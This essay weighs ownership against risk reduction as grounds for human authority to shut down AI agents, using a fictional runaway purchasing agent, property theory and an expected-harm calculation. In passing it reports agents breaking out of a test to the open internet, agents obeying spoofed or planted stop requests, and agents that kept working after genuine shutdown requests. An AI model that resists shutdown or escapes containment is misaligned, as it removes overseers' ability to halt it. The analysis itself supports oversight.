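# Ownership or Risk Reduction: What Justifies Human Authority to Shut Down AI Agents

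## AI agents, their off-switches and the two grounds for using them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks through tools and accounts with little human supervision. A chatbot can recommend a supplier, but an agent can also open an account with the supplier, place an order and pay for it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots", because an agent acts toward a user's goal and needs only limited human involvement.

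People who build, run or regulate AI agents claim the authority to switch them off, and there are two different justifications for this claim. The ownership ground bases the authority on property in the agent, or on the right of the firm using it to run its own affairs. The risk ground bases it on the harm that stopping the agent prevents. Most of the time both grounds support a shutdown, as when a firm stops its own malfunctioning software, and nobody asks what justifies it. The grounds conflict when a firm wants to keep running an agent that is harming someone else.

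### The parties and a running case

A retailer, for example, uses an AI purchasing agent to restock its shops. A developer trained the agent's model and runs it on its own machines. The program that turns the model's output into purchases runs on servers that the retailer rents from a cloud company. An employee in the buying department sets the agent's weekly targets. One Friday night, the agent begins flooding a supplier with false orders. Each order carries the retailer's valid credentials, so the supplier's system accepts it and reserves the stock. By midnight, the supplier is turning real customers away.

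The retailer is the operator, the firm that puts the agent to work for its own purposes (a "deployer" in the EU AI Act). The employee is a user and the cloud company is the host. The supplier is an outsider, with no part in making, running or hosting the agent, and is not a public authority. Real supply chains are often longer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes the model's provider from the provider of the finished system, which may be a separate software firm. For simplicity, the retailer in this case deals directly with the developer.

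The case is fictional, but similar things have happened. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna, an agent that chooses the stock and sets the prices for a whole shop in San Francisco. Lawyers have begun to plan for more serious mistakes. *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, a guide for manufacturers by the law firm Foley & Lardner, includes an agent that misreads duplicated demand data and places excess purchase orders, leading to disputes over cancellation.

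*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and included only systems that could work without continuous user input, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the conversation and cope with loosely worded tasks. A script that reorders soap when the shelf runs low would fail most of these tests, so it would not count as an agent even though it places orders. Nearly all the agents in the survey ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A developer that withdraws its model to stop one retailer's agent may therefore stop thousands of agents belonging to people who have done nothing wrong.

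### What a shutdown stops

"There's no actual red button that can shut off AI," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026); companies can turn off individual servers, but strong systems run across many machines. Even an agent used by a single retailer has no such button, because different parties control its parts.

The legal scholar Oren Perez makes the most useful division, between the model and the program that acts on its output. A model asked to send an order only emits a request. The order goes out only when the program, which holds the account and the password, executes that request. Likewise, any output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program acts on it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) works outward from this division to six sites at which somebody can halt a running agent.

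| Site | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It generates no further output | The program may still carry out instructions already issued | Developer |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The program loses access to a tool | The program may retry, or reach the same end by another route | Operator |
| The program's server | The program stops running | The program can start again on another server | Operator or host |
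| The model's servers | The model answers no more requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Developer |
| The chips | The processors become unavailable | Existing export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment goes dead | Logs may be corrupted, and effects elsewhere remain | Utility or data centre |

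In the retailer's case, if the developer acts first and cuts off the model, the agent creates no new orders, but any already waiting in the program's queue, perhaps a few hundred, still go out. If the retailer instead revokes the agent's login to the supplier's ordering portal, orders through the portal stop, but the agent also has an email account and may start sending orders that way. If the cloud company shuts down the server, both the queued and the emailed orders stop, unless the retailer has taken the normally sensible precaution of setting up a backup server that starts automatically when the main one fails.

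None of these acts cancels an order that the supplier has already accepted. Perez calls this the blind spot of stop, because halting an agent at any site leaves sent messages, completed payments and changed records as they are. So when a person claims the authority to "shut down" an agent, it helps to know which act they mean and whether they also claim the authority to clean up afterwards. Cancelling orders in the retailer's name is a much greater intervention in a business than switching off a server.

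Perez does not offer the six sites as a complete list. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart, but they communicated through a shared store of software components and broke out to the open internet. Closing that channel would have been another way to stop them as a group.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examine the same problem from the perspective of whoever must order the shutdown. *AI Kill Switches* describes switches at levels from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Actions at every level can be targeted or broad. An operator can block one network address or many, and someone in a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions cut off service to more bystanders. Blocking an account or address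 may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may require several broad measures at once.

Before ordering any of this, a person needs to know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism, and how to check afterwards that it worked. The supplier on Friday night knows almost none of this. It sees the orders but cannot tell whether they come from a faulty agent, a thief with the retailer's password, or a retailer preparing for a very large sale. The cloud company knows where the server is but has no reason to suspect it.

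CSET calls the party at each switch the "intervention owner", a term that could mislead. It means whoever has technical control of the switch and can execute a shutdown. Feldgoise and colleagues add that this party may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The ownership ground depends on a right, which is different from technical control of the switch.

### Being able to stop an agent and having the authority to

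A night technician at the cloud company can shut down the retailer's server with one command, but being able to do so does not establish whether the technician is permitted to. Perez distinguishes technical affordances, the forms of interruption that are materially possible, from interruption authority, which concerns who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection.

Anyone near an escalator is both able and allowed to press its red stop button. With AI agents, the ability to stop the system and the authority to do so can belong to different people. A judge may have full authority to order a halt but no way to reach the server. Perez does not regard this separation as a defect in itself, because a regulator can order a private firm to use a control that the firm maintains. The difficulty is that the developer, operator and host can each stop only part of an agent's activity,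 and nobody has authority over all of it.

Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code incidents of AI harm from a public database, and in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop might have happened but did not, the missing element was mostly authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems. The finding is suggestive at best, because judging that somebody could have stopped a system means guessing about events that never took place. The purchasing agent also belongs to both groups, since it is an agentic system doing economic harm. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect too much from a theory of authority, because even a clear right to stop the agent does little to help the supplier at midnight if it has no number to ring.

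Authority also has to be recognisable to the agent receiving the order. Perez reports a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to stand down. The agent shut itself off, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models and found that some wrongly obeyed stop requests the testers had planted in ordinary data files, and some kept working even after verifying that a request was genuine.

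Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order them. Researchers use formal models such as the off-switch game to study when an agent will have that disposition, which is a separate question from who is entitled to give the order.

### Liberties, claims, powers and duties

"The right to shut down an agent" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. The standard way to distinguish them comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005).

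A person has a liberty to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. The Encyclopedia calls this a "privilege". The retailer has a liberty to switch off its purchasing agent on an ordinary day, as long as it hasn't promised anyone that it would keep the agent running.

A person has a claim against another party when that party owes her a duty to do or refrain from something. Under an ordinary hosting contract, for example, a retailer has a claim against the cloud company not to have its server shut down in the middle of the month.

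Each duty corresponds to a claim held by someone else, and a duty can require a shutdown as well as forbid one. If the retailer has promised the supplier to halt automatic ordering on notice of an error, once the supplier gives notice, the retailer has a duty to shut the agent down and the supplier has a claim to have it shut down.

A power is the ability to change what liberties, claims and duties people have. Few statutes on AI give a public authority the legal power to order the cloud company to stop the server, but suppose an authority has that power and uses it. The company, which until then owed the retailer a duty to keep the server running, now has a duty to stop it. The authority has changed what everyone else involved may do, and it has done so by issuing an order rather than by acting on the machine itself.

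These distinctions matter most where people confuse a liberty with a claim. If the supplier has only a liberty to knock the agent offline, it wrongs nobody by trying, but the retailer has no duty to let the attempt succeed. If the retailer has a liberty to restart the agent, the two could keep stopping and restarting it without either wronging the other. Hobbes's state of nature is similar, in that everyone may defend himself and nobody has a claim against attack. Anyone who wants the agent to stay off also needs either a claim that others not restart it or a power to forbid them to.

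### The two grounds as arguments

The ownership ground, put briefly, runs as follows.

1. The agent is the operator's property, or part of a business that the operator has a right to run as it sees fit.
2. Whoever has such a right over a thing may stop using it at any time and for any reason, and other people may not interfere with it without permission.
3. An AI agent has no claim of its own that would make it an exception.
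4. So the operator may shut the agent down at any time and for any reason, and others may do so only with the operator's permission.

The risk ground starts from the people whom the agent affects.

1. The agent is causing serious harm to others, or is likely to.
2. Shutting it down would prevent much of that harm, at a cost clearly smaller than the harm prevented.
3. When stopping a thing would prevent harm on those terms, anyone suitably placed may stop it, whoever owns it.
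4. So anyone suitably placed may shut the agent down.

The ownership argument has the advantage of being familiar, since people stop their own machines every day and owe nobody an explanation. In the retailer's case, though, it is hard to say what the retailer owns. It perhaps owns the program, the account and the data, but it uses the developer's model under licence and rents the server. Property rights also have limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's right in her computer includes no privilege to use it as a weapon. By the same reasoning, the retailer may have no liberty to leave its agent running once it knows about the false orders. Concluding that the supplier may switch the agent off requires a further premise, which the risk ground supplies.

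The risk argument depends largely on what "suitably placed" means. On a loose reading, anyone who can reach an off-switch may use it, including a competitor with a grudge and a plausible story. A stricter reading limits this to people who know enough to be confident of the danger and can stop it without shutting down many unrelated systems. The supplier may then not qualify, even though it is the injured party. The argument also leaves open whether the harm has to be real or whether a reasonable belief in it is enough.

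To be useful in practice, either ground has to establish who may stop an agent, for what reasons, whether they must, and who pays. Under the ownership ground, the retailer may stop the agent, and so may anyone it has authorised, such as the employee in the buying department or a cloud company acting under a clause in its contract. The risk-reduction ground gives the retailer no special standing beyond being close to a switch, and the developer and the host may be just as well placed to stop the agent.

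The two grounds differ more sharply in the reasons they require. An owner needs no reason, so the retailer may stop a harmless agent because the subscription has become too expensive. The risk ground does not apply to that stop. Authority based on risk ends when the danger does. If a cloud company shuts the server down on Friday to protect the supplier, and the retailer then fixes the fault, the company cannot use the same reason to keep the server off on Monday.

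Both arguments conclude only that somebody may stop the agent, not that anyone has a duty to. Someone can die when many people are permitted to stop a machine and none of them does. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. According to Perez, every one of those riders was able and authorized to press the stop button. Owning an agent gives a retailer no reason to get up at midnight to stop it. The risk ground can more easily be extended to a duty, since the harm that permits a stop is also a reason to make one, but it needs an extra premise about who owes what to strangers.

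The remaining question is who pays for the loss a shutdown causes. Suppose the cloud company stops the server, and the orders turn out to have been genuine, for a promotion that the retailer had kept quiet. The retailer loses a weekend's sales. If only ownership can justify a stop, the company interfered with something it did not own and must compensate the retailer. If risk can justify a stop, whether the company must pay depends on whether its mistake was reasonable. Even a stop that everyone agrees was right leaves a loss, and permission to interfere with someone's business does not settle who bears it.

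## The case from ownership: the agent is someone's property

Owning a thing means holding several rights over it, only some of which bear on switching it off. The best-known list is in the legal scholar Tony Honoré's 1961 essay "Ownership", which sets out eleven "incidents", the rights, powers, duties and limits that make up full ownership in a developed legal system. The table applies them to an AI agent.

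| Incident | What it gives or imposes | Bearing on shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Exclusive control of the thing | Others may not interfere with the agent or its switches |
| Right to use | Use at the owner's own choice | The owner may stop using the agent |
| Right to manage | Deciding who else may use the thing, and how | The owner may order others to stop the agent, or forbid them to |
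| Right to the income | Profit from letting others use it | None directly |
| Right to the capital | Power to sell it; liberty to consume or destroy it | The owner may delete the agent or sell it |
| Right to security | Protection against losing ownership without consent | Others cannot take the authority for themselves |
| Transmissibility | Ownership passes to successors | The authority passes with it |
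| Absence of term | Ownership has no expiry date | The authority does not lapse |
| Duty to prevent harm | The owner may not use the thing harmfully or let others do so | The owner may have to stop the agent |
| Liability to execution | Creditors can take the thing for unpaid debts | The authority may pass to a creditor |
| Residuary character | Lapsed rights in the thing return to the owner | Control returns when a lease or licence ends |

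The liberty to switch an agent off comes from the rights to use and manage it. Someone who may use a thing as she likes may also leave it idle, and someone who decides who else may use it can tell those users to stop. Deleting the agent requires a further right, the right to the capital, which includes the liberty to destroy a thing. A person who hires a car, for example, may leave it parked all week but may not scrap it, because the hire company has kept the right to the capital.

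Excluding other people depends on claims, not liberties. The right to possess gives the owner a claim that everyone else leave the thing alone. An outsider therefore wrongs the retailer by stopping its purchasing agent without permission, or by restarting it after the retailer has stopped it. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* argues that the "bundle of rights" is a mixture of claims, liberties, powers and immunities. One party can hold some of these without the rest, so the retailer may be free to stop its agent but not to delete the model.

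The right to exclude others can also help the victim of a faulty agent. The supplier owns its ordering portal, so unless it has promised to accept the retailer's orders, it may block the retailer's login on Friday night without asking anyone. Ownership gives the supplier no such remedy when the harm comes through a channel it does not own.

Honoré's list is open to dispute. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property*, philosophers disagree about which entitlements are essential to property, and even about whether the concept makes sense apart from a particular legal system. The bigger problem for the ownership case is that Honoré describes what owners have without arguing that AI agents are the kind of thing people may own. Citing his list to someone who doubts that people may own them therefore assumes the point in dispute.

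### Labour as a title to the agent

The classic argument for private ownership comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke reasons that every person owns himself and therefore owns his labour. A person who takes something out of its natural state mixes his labour with it, and nobody else then has a right to it, provided he leaves "enough, and as good" for others.

Locke's argument suits agents fairly well. His farmer improved existing land, whereas no purchasing agent existed until people trained a model and wrote a program around it. The developer's work also leaves other people free to train their own models, if they can afford the chips. Locke can also explain why the company owns a model that its engineers built, because he counts the turf his servant cut as his own property.

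Locke is less helpful on which of several contributors is the owner. He lists the people whose work goes into a loaf of bread, including the ploughman, the thresher and the baker, but also those who trained the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough. He uses the list to show that labour accounts for nine-tenths or even ninety-nine hundredths of a thing's value, but he does not say how to divide ownership of the loaf. A similar list for the retailer's agent would include the engineers, the chip makers, the writers of the model's training text, and the employee who wrote the agent's instructions. Most of these people sold their labour, and contracts settle what they can still claim. Writers whose work the developer used without asking have a better grievance, but it concerns payment or consent and gives them no obvious claim that the agent keep running. Doubts about who owns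 the agent weaken an owner's right to exclude others more than they weaken the liberty to stop running it.

Locke also limits how much a person may own. A man may take only as much as he can use before it spoils, and the rest belongs to others, since "Nothing was made by God for Man to spoil or destroy." Someone who lets his venison rot has taken from his neighbour's share and can be punished. On this view a developer may use its model and keep others out, but its right to erase a working model that other people could have used is less clear.

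### The right to destroy

Until 1999 Black's Law Dictionary, a standard American reference, defined an owner as someone who could do as he pleased with a thing, "even to spoil or destroy it". The law professor Lior Strahilevitz, in *The Right To Destroy* (2005), found that the editors' removal of this phrase matched a trend in the courts, which had grown hostile to owners who wanted to destroy valuable property. Strahilevitz defends those owners, with qualifications.

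Roman lawyers recognised a *jus abutendi*, a right to use up or destroy what one owns. Some early American judges inferred milder rights from it, reasoning that an owner who may destroy a thing may also do something less drastic with it. The same reasoning offers a quick argument for shutdown, that anyone who may delete an agent may also switch it off.

An owner's right to destroy property is a weak basis for the authority to shut down an agent, because that right is less secure than the authority it is meant to support. *The Government's Right to Destroy* (2015) describes destruction as a disfavoured right compared with the rights to use, exclude and transfer, and lists the rules that restrict it, from arson laws to zoning and historic preservation. The right to use is a better basis for an operator, since turning something off doesn't require a right to destroy it, just as a homeowner can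 turn off the lights without having a right to demolish the house.

Most shutdowns do not destroy the agent. Strahilevitz says that an owner destroys a durable thing by eliminating the value of every otherwise valuable future interest in it. By this definition, an owner destroys nothing by halting an agent that can run again tomorrow, or by erasing a program that the retailer can reinstall in ten minutes. Erasing the only copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, does count as destruction.

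Strahilevitz's most useful argument for the case from ownership concerns Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, but Brod published them. Strahilevitz thinks a court should let a modern Kafka's manuscripts be destroyed, and two of his four reasons also apply to AI developers. The first is that writers will attempt riskier work if they know they can destroy their drafts. A developer that had to preserve every model it trained might train fewer experimental ones. The second is that a maker is the best judge of which products would damage its reputation, which is why the law does not force Hugo Boss to sell its substandard clothes. A developer likewise has good reason to take a bad model out of circulation. The other two reasons, which concern what an author expresses by destroying a work and the wrong of making him speak when he would rather stay silent,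 have little to do with an agent that restocks shops.

Strahilevitz's defence considers only a sole owner, so it does not cover a co-owner who destroys shared property. It also makes an exception for papers that are valuable as evidence. If the retailer wipes its agent and the agent's logs on Saturday morning, it may erase the only record that would let the supplier prove its loss.

### Owning robots and answering for them

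In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people fully own robots and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. She concludes that people should not describe robots as persons or hold them legally or morally responsible for what they do. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she said she regrets the paper's title because readers cannot hear "slaves" without thinking of humans who are owned.

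The argument from ownership depends on authorship. In *Robots don't threaten, but may be useful threats*, a post for the Princeton blog Freedom to Tinker, Bryson defines a moral agent as something society holds responsible for the changes it causes. She argues that humans have "full authorship" over what robots can do and what they aim at, and concludes that society should not hold robots responsible.

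Getting from there to shutdown authority requires the further premise that people who must answer for a thing should be able to stop it, which seems right. If the retailer has to pay for the false orders, it has a strong complaint against anyone who would keep it from stopping them. This is probably the best moral argument from ownership because, unlike Locke's, it gives shutdown authority to whoever bears the consequences rather than whoever did the most work.

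"Full authorship" is an overstatement for current agents. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, for example, the agents communicated with one another, which the engineers had not intended. But people can be responsible for what they set in motion without having chosen everything it does, as dog owners are, so the conclusion does not require full authorship. Responsibility also gives the owner a reason to use the switch as well as a right to, so an operator who accepts Bryson's argument cannot maintain that stopping a harmful agent is entirely optional.

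Bryson argues for responsibility, but she mostly takes ownership as given. In a 2016 addition to *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she calls it a political and economic reality that "if we manufacture something, we'll own it." She infers that people should not manufacture moral subjects, beings it would be wrong to own. Her premise is a plausible prediction about markets and law, but it does not show that the owners would be entitled to what they made.

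### Running one's own affairs

All of these arguments are weak in practice in the retailer's case, because the retailer owns so little of its agent. A second ownership argument, which may be called operator sovereignty, avoids this problem. It holds that a person may run her own affairs, hand a task to somebody or something else, and take it back without explaining why. A householder who asks a neighbour to water the plants may change her mind, and she does not need to own the neighbour or the watering can. Likewise, the retailer owns its money and trading name, and the agent has access to them only because the retailer allowed it.

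The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, gives this idea a precise form. The standard American summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). Kolt quotes its definition, under which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". The principal needs no grounds to revoke the agent's authority and can do so by telling the agent. A principal who has promised not to revoke it still has the power to do so. If a firm hires a sales agent for a year and dismisses her in March, it may owe her damages, but she loses her authority to make contracts for it once she is told. In Hohfeld's terms, the firm had the power to end her authority but not the liberty to do so. The main exception is authority given to protect an interest of the agent's own, such as a lender's authority to sell the collateral for a loan.

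The principal's broad power is justified because an agent can change her legal position by making contracts in her name. If she could not withdraw that authority, the agent could go on binding her against her will. Lawyers seldom need to state this justification, because the principal's control is already part of the definition of agency.

Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that AI agents are fundamentally software, and that applying agency law to them directly is not the best way to understand or manage them. They instead treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet". Revocation shows why direct application is difficult. A human sales agent who is told that she no longer has authority understands that she must stop, and the law can hold her liable if she continues. Giving the same notice to a program has no effect if the program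 does not process the message.

The retailer can cancel the agent's credentials, after which the system at the other end refuses its requests. Desai and Riedl point to the interfaces through which programs exchange requests as one means of keeping an agent within its authority, and they consider such software controls arguably stronger than the law's discipline of a human agent. Kolt asks whether an AI agent may delegate part of its work to other agents. If the retailer's agent has done so, cancelling one login may leave a second agent still ordering, so the controls have to cover that agent too.

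Under agency law, a principal who revokes an agent's authority in private can remain bound to outsiders who reasonably believe that the agent still has it. By analogy, if the retailer switches its agent off at midnight but orders already in the queue reach a supplier that doesn't know about the shutdown, the retailer may have to honour them.

Operator sovereignty covers less than ownership does. It entitles the retailer only to withdraw the agent from the retailer's own business, not to delete the developer's model or stop it for other customers. But a consumer who owns only an account has the same authority over a personal shopping assistant as a large company has over its purchasing system.

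### What kind of authority this is

On either strand of the argument, the owner needs no reason to shut the agent down. If the retailer stops an agent that works well on a whim, that may be foolish, but it wrongs no one unless the retailer has promised not to do so.

An owner's authority over an agent also includes a claim that nobody else interfere with the agent itself. If an operator's authority rests instead on running her own affairs, her claim is against interference with her business, so it protects the agent only while it is doing her work.

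Owners can transfer their authority to stop an agent. If the retailer sells its business, the buyer acquires the right to stop the purchasing agent along with the leases and the stock, even if nobody at the buyer's firm has heard of the agent. This would be odd on the risk ground, which bases authority on being well placed to prevent harm. An owner can also waive the authority or share it. The retailer might promise an online marketplace to keep its agent running through December, or accept a licence that lets the developer disable the agent remotely. Whether the promise removes the retailer's power to stop the agent, or only makes stopping it a breach that the retailer must pay for, depends on the strand of the ownership case. The comparison with agency law suggests that the retailer keeps the power but must pay for the breach.

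Finally, the authority carries no duty to use it, so a retailer that sleeps through Friday night has merely failed to exercise a right.

### Harmful use

Honoré counts the duty to prevent harm as part of ownership, so owning the agent may oblige the retailer to stop it once the retailer learns of the false orders.

A defender of the ownership argument can accept this without weakening the argument much. The duty restricts what the owner may do with the agent, but it does not transfer the owner's rights to the victim. A man who plays loud music at three in the morning breaches a duty to his neighbours, but he still has a right to keep them out of his flat. So the owner still needs no reason to stop an agent, although he may well need one to keep it running.

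The reply is correct, but it does not show that the owner's claim to exclude others outweighs every injury the agent might cause, and nothing in Honoré's list supports that. Even Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist who called property a "sole and despotic dominion", thought the common law let a man burn down his own house only if the fire did not threaten his neighbours' houses.

### Making a child

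Parents make their children but do not own them, which is an obvious difficulty for Locke's theory. He addresses it in the first of the *Two Treatises of Government*, arguing against Sir Robert Filmer's claim that fathers hold absolute power over the children they beget. Locke answers that a giver may not always take back a gift. He adds that parents do not really make their children, because they do not understand how the body works and most were not thinking about a child when they conceived one. Even if begetting did give dominion, the mother would have at least an equal share. A being who could truly fashion a living creature "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", but only God can make one. Locke therefore holds in the *Second Treatise of Government* that human beings are the property of God, "whose workmanship they are".

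Developers have a stronger claim to be makers than the parents Locke discusses, because they intend to make what they make, but they may not understand it well enough to repair it. Locke challenges anyone who claims to have made a child to mend it when it is out of order, or "at least tell wherein the defects lie." Kolt describes AI agents as making uninterpretable decisions, and a developer whose agent suddenly floods a supplier with orders may be unable to find the fault.

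A defender might reply that most owners are not makers. The retailer bought or licensed what it uses, so its authority does not depend on having made it. Locke also lets a farmer own his harvest without understanding how wheat grows. His test of understanding applies to making a creature with "a living and rational soul", and it matters for agents only if they resemble children more than wheat. So the labour argument cannot prove that an agent is the kind of thing people may own, because it already assumes that the agent has no claim of its own.

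### Things that can be copied

Honoré's incidents of ownership fit things that only one person can possess at a time, but an agent's program can be copied. The retailer may delete its copy while a former employee keeps another on a laptop. Copyright and trade secret law partly fill this gap by letting an owner forbid others to copy or use the program, but they do not enable the retailer to delete the former employee's copy.

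Copying also weakens the moral case for excluding others. Locke thought nobody could complain that another man drank from a river if a whole river was left for him to drink. The former employee who runs the copy takes nothing from the retailer's use of the original.

Operator sovereignty handles easy copying better than property in the agent does. Copying the program does not copy the retailer's money, and once the retailer cancels the credentials, copies that relied on them can no longer spend that money, wherever they are running. Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, sees easy copying as a further reason to keep responsibility with people. She argues that anything companies can manufacture and quickly replicate would become "just a vector of power for capital" if society gave it responsibility. A firm could presumably produce as many agents as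 it needed to take the blame.

Both strands have trouble justifying the shutdown of a copy that works for nobody. Suppose the retailer goes bankrupt and its agent keeps running on a prepaid server, or someone releases an agent onto the internet and disappears. No operator is left to withdraw the task. The developer may have published the model for anyone to use, and so given up its right to forbid the copy. The owner of each machine may still remove whatever is running there. But if the agent has spread to a thousand machines whose owners do not know about it, ownership gives no single party the authority to stop every copy.

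## The case from risk: a dangerous agent may be stopped

The argument from risk depends only on the harm an agent does, so it applies easily even to an agent that has spread to a thousand machines and works for nobody, which is a hard case for the argument from ownership.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others", and that his own good is not reason enough. This implies that preventing harm can justify interference, though people usually quote it as a protection for individuals. Mill adds that if "a public authority, or even a private person" sees someone evidently preparing a crime, they may step in before he commits it.

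Switching off a purchasing agent that floods a supplier with false orders interferes with the liberty of the retailer using it. Mill's principle allows this because the supplier is losing customers, but would not allow it if the agent were only buying far too many candles with the retailer's own money. In Mill's example, anyone may pull back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, a bystander should warn him and let him decide. A cloud company that notices the excess candle orders should likewise call the retailer and leave the server running.

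Mill's readers disagree about what counts as harm. Some think that a person suffers harm only when someone violates her rights, but *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that a violation of rights is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The customers whom the supplier turns away on Friday night probably had no right to the stock, so their loss counts as harm only on the broader reading. That reading also counts the trade a rival shopkeeper loses because the retailer's agent is good at its job, but this loss alone doesn't justify shutting the agent down. Mill says that once someone's conduct damages the interests of others, society has "jurisdiction" over it, and people may then discuss whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Interfering to protect a shopkeeper from a more efficient competitor usually would not promote it.

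The permission to defend other people leads to a similar conclusion. Parry and Frowe (2021), in *Self-defense*, describe a jealous attacker whose victim can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks the victim may throw it, although Parry and Frowe add that it is surprisingly hard to explain why, or where the permission ends. Halting a program requires a much weaker permission, because it does not normally cause anyone physical injury. If a bystander may break a man's arm to prevent a serious harm, it would be strange if she could not switch off a server to prevent the same harm.

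Proportion to the threat and necessity for averting it are among the conditions on defensive force that Lazar sets out in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*. The law also requires the threat to be imminent. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that this requirement is a mistake because it forbids force even when force is the only way a person could defend himself. AI agents give this argument some support, since an agent that is copying itself to other people's machines may do no damage until next month, but tonight may be the last time a single person can stop it.

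### Expected harm and the cost of stopping

Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that defence always comes before the act it responds to, and that almost none of the large literature specifies how probable that act must be to justify defence. For AI agents, a natural proposal is to stop one when the expected harm averted exceeds the expected loss from stopping it.

Let p be the probability that the agent causes a certain harm if it keeps running, H the size of that harm, r the fraction of the expected harm that a shutdown would remove, and C the expected cost of the shutdown to everyone it affects. The test is then to stop the agent if

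p × H × r > C.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing $10 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $200,000. Shutting it down would prevent only 90% of that, or $180,000, because some damage is already under way. If the shutdown costs $50,000 in lost business, its expected benefit is still far greater than its cost.

A hundred such shutdowns cost $5 million and prevent $18 million of harm on average, even though in 98 cases out of 100 the agent would have done no damage and the shutdown will look like a waste of money. At these costs, stopping the agent is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above one in 180, or about 0.6%.

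### The owner's share of the harm

Now suppose the agent's owner decides whether to stop it. The owner is a firm that can lose only $2 million before it goes bankrupt, so it would bear a fifth of a $10 million harm and other people would bear the rest. Stopping the agent still costs the firm $50,000 but reduces its own expected loss by only $36,000, a fifth of $180,000. The firm therefore keeps the agent running, which saves it $14,000 in expectation and leaves everyone else with $144,000 of expected harm that a shutdown would have prevented.

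A firm in this position will not stop its agent until the probability of harm reaches one in 36, or about 2.8%. Between 0.6% and 2.8%, a self-interested owner leaves the agent running even though people as a whole would be better off if it were shut down.

This gap is the main argument against leaving the decision to owners. The argument applies even to careful owners, since the firm in the example knows the odds and calculates correctly. A better switch or a more detailed warning would not change its decision. Some owners will stop an agent out of conscience at their own expense, but the people at risk have no reason to rely on that.

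Owners often know the most about the costs of shutting down their agents, which is a reason to let them decide, but their knowledge is less reassuring when it comes to risks. Perez observes that the party best placed to evaluate an AI system also has legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it in operation, so it has a motive to understate the danger. Making owners liable for all the harm their agents do would give them reason to take full account of that harm, provided they could afford to pay for it.

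### What happened in 1,213 incidents

The arithmetic shows that owners can have a reason to leave dangerous systems running. Perez's incident study gives some evidence on how often such systems do keep running. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of reported harms and near harms that the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop a coding scheme, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each code the remaining 1,400 without access to the other's answers. He then excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

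The two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what, if anything, had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Agreement on feasibility was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez decided some of the disputed cases himself and settled the others by fixed rules, resolving remaining doubts against his own thesis.

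In 972 of the incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay within a day of its first racist posts. Government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a real kill switch, made up only 32.

Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system with existing means but did not. In another 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to carry out or compel a stop. In the remaining 126, the necessary technology was missing.

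| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| All | 506 | 126 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| System not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 |

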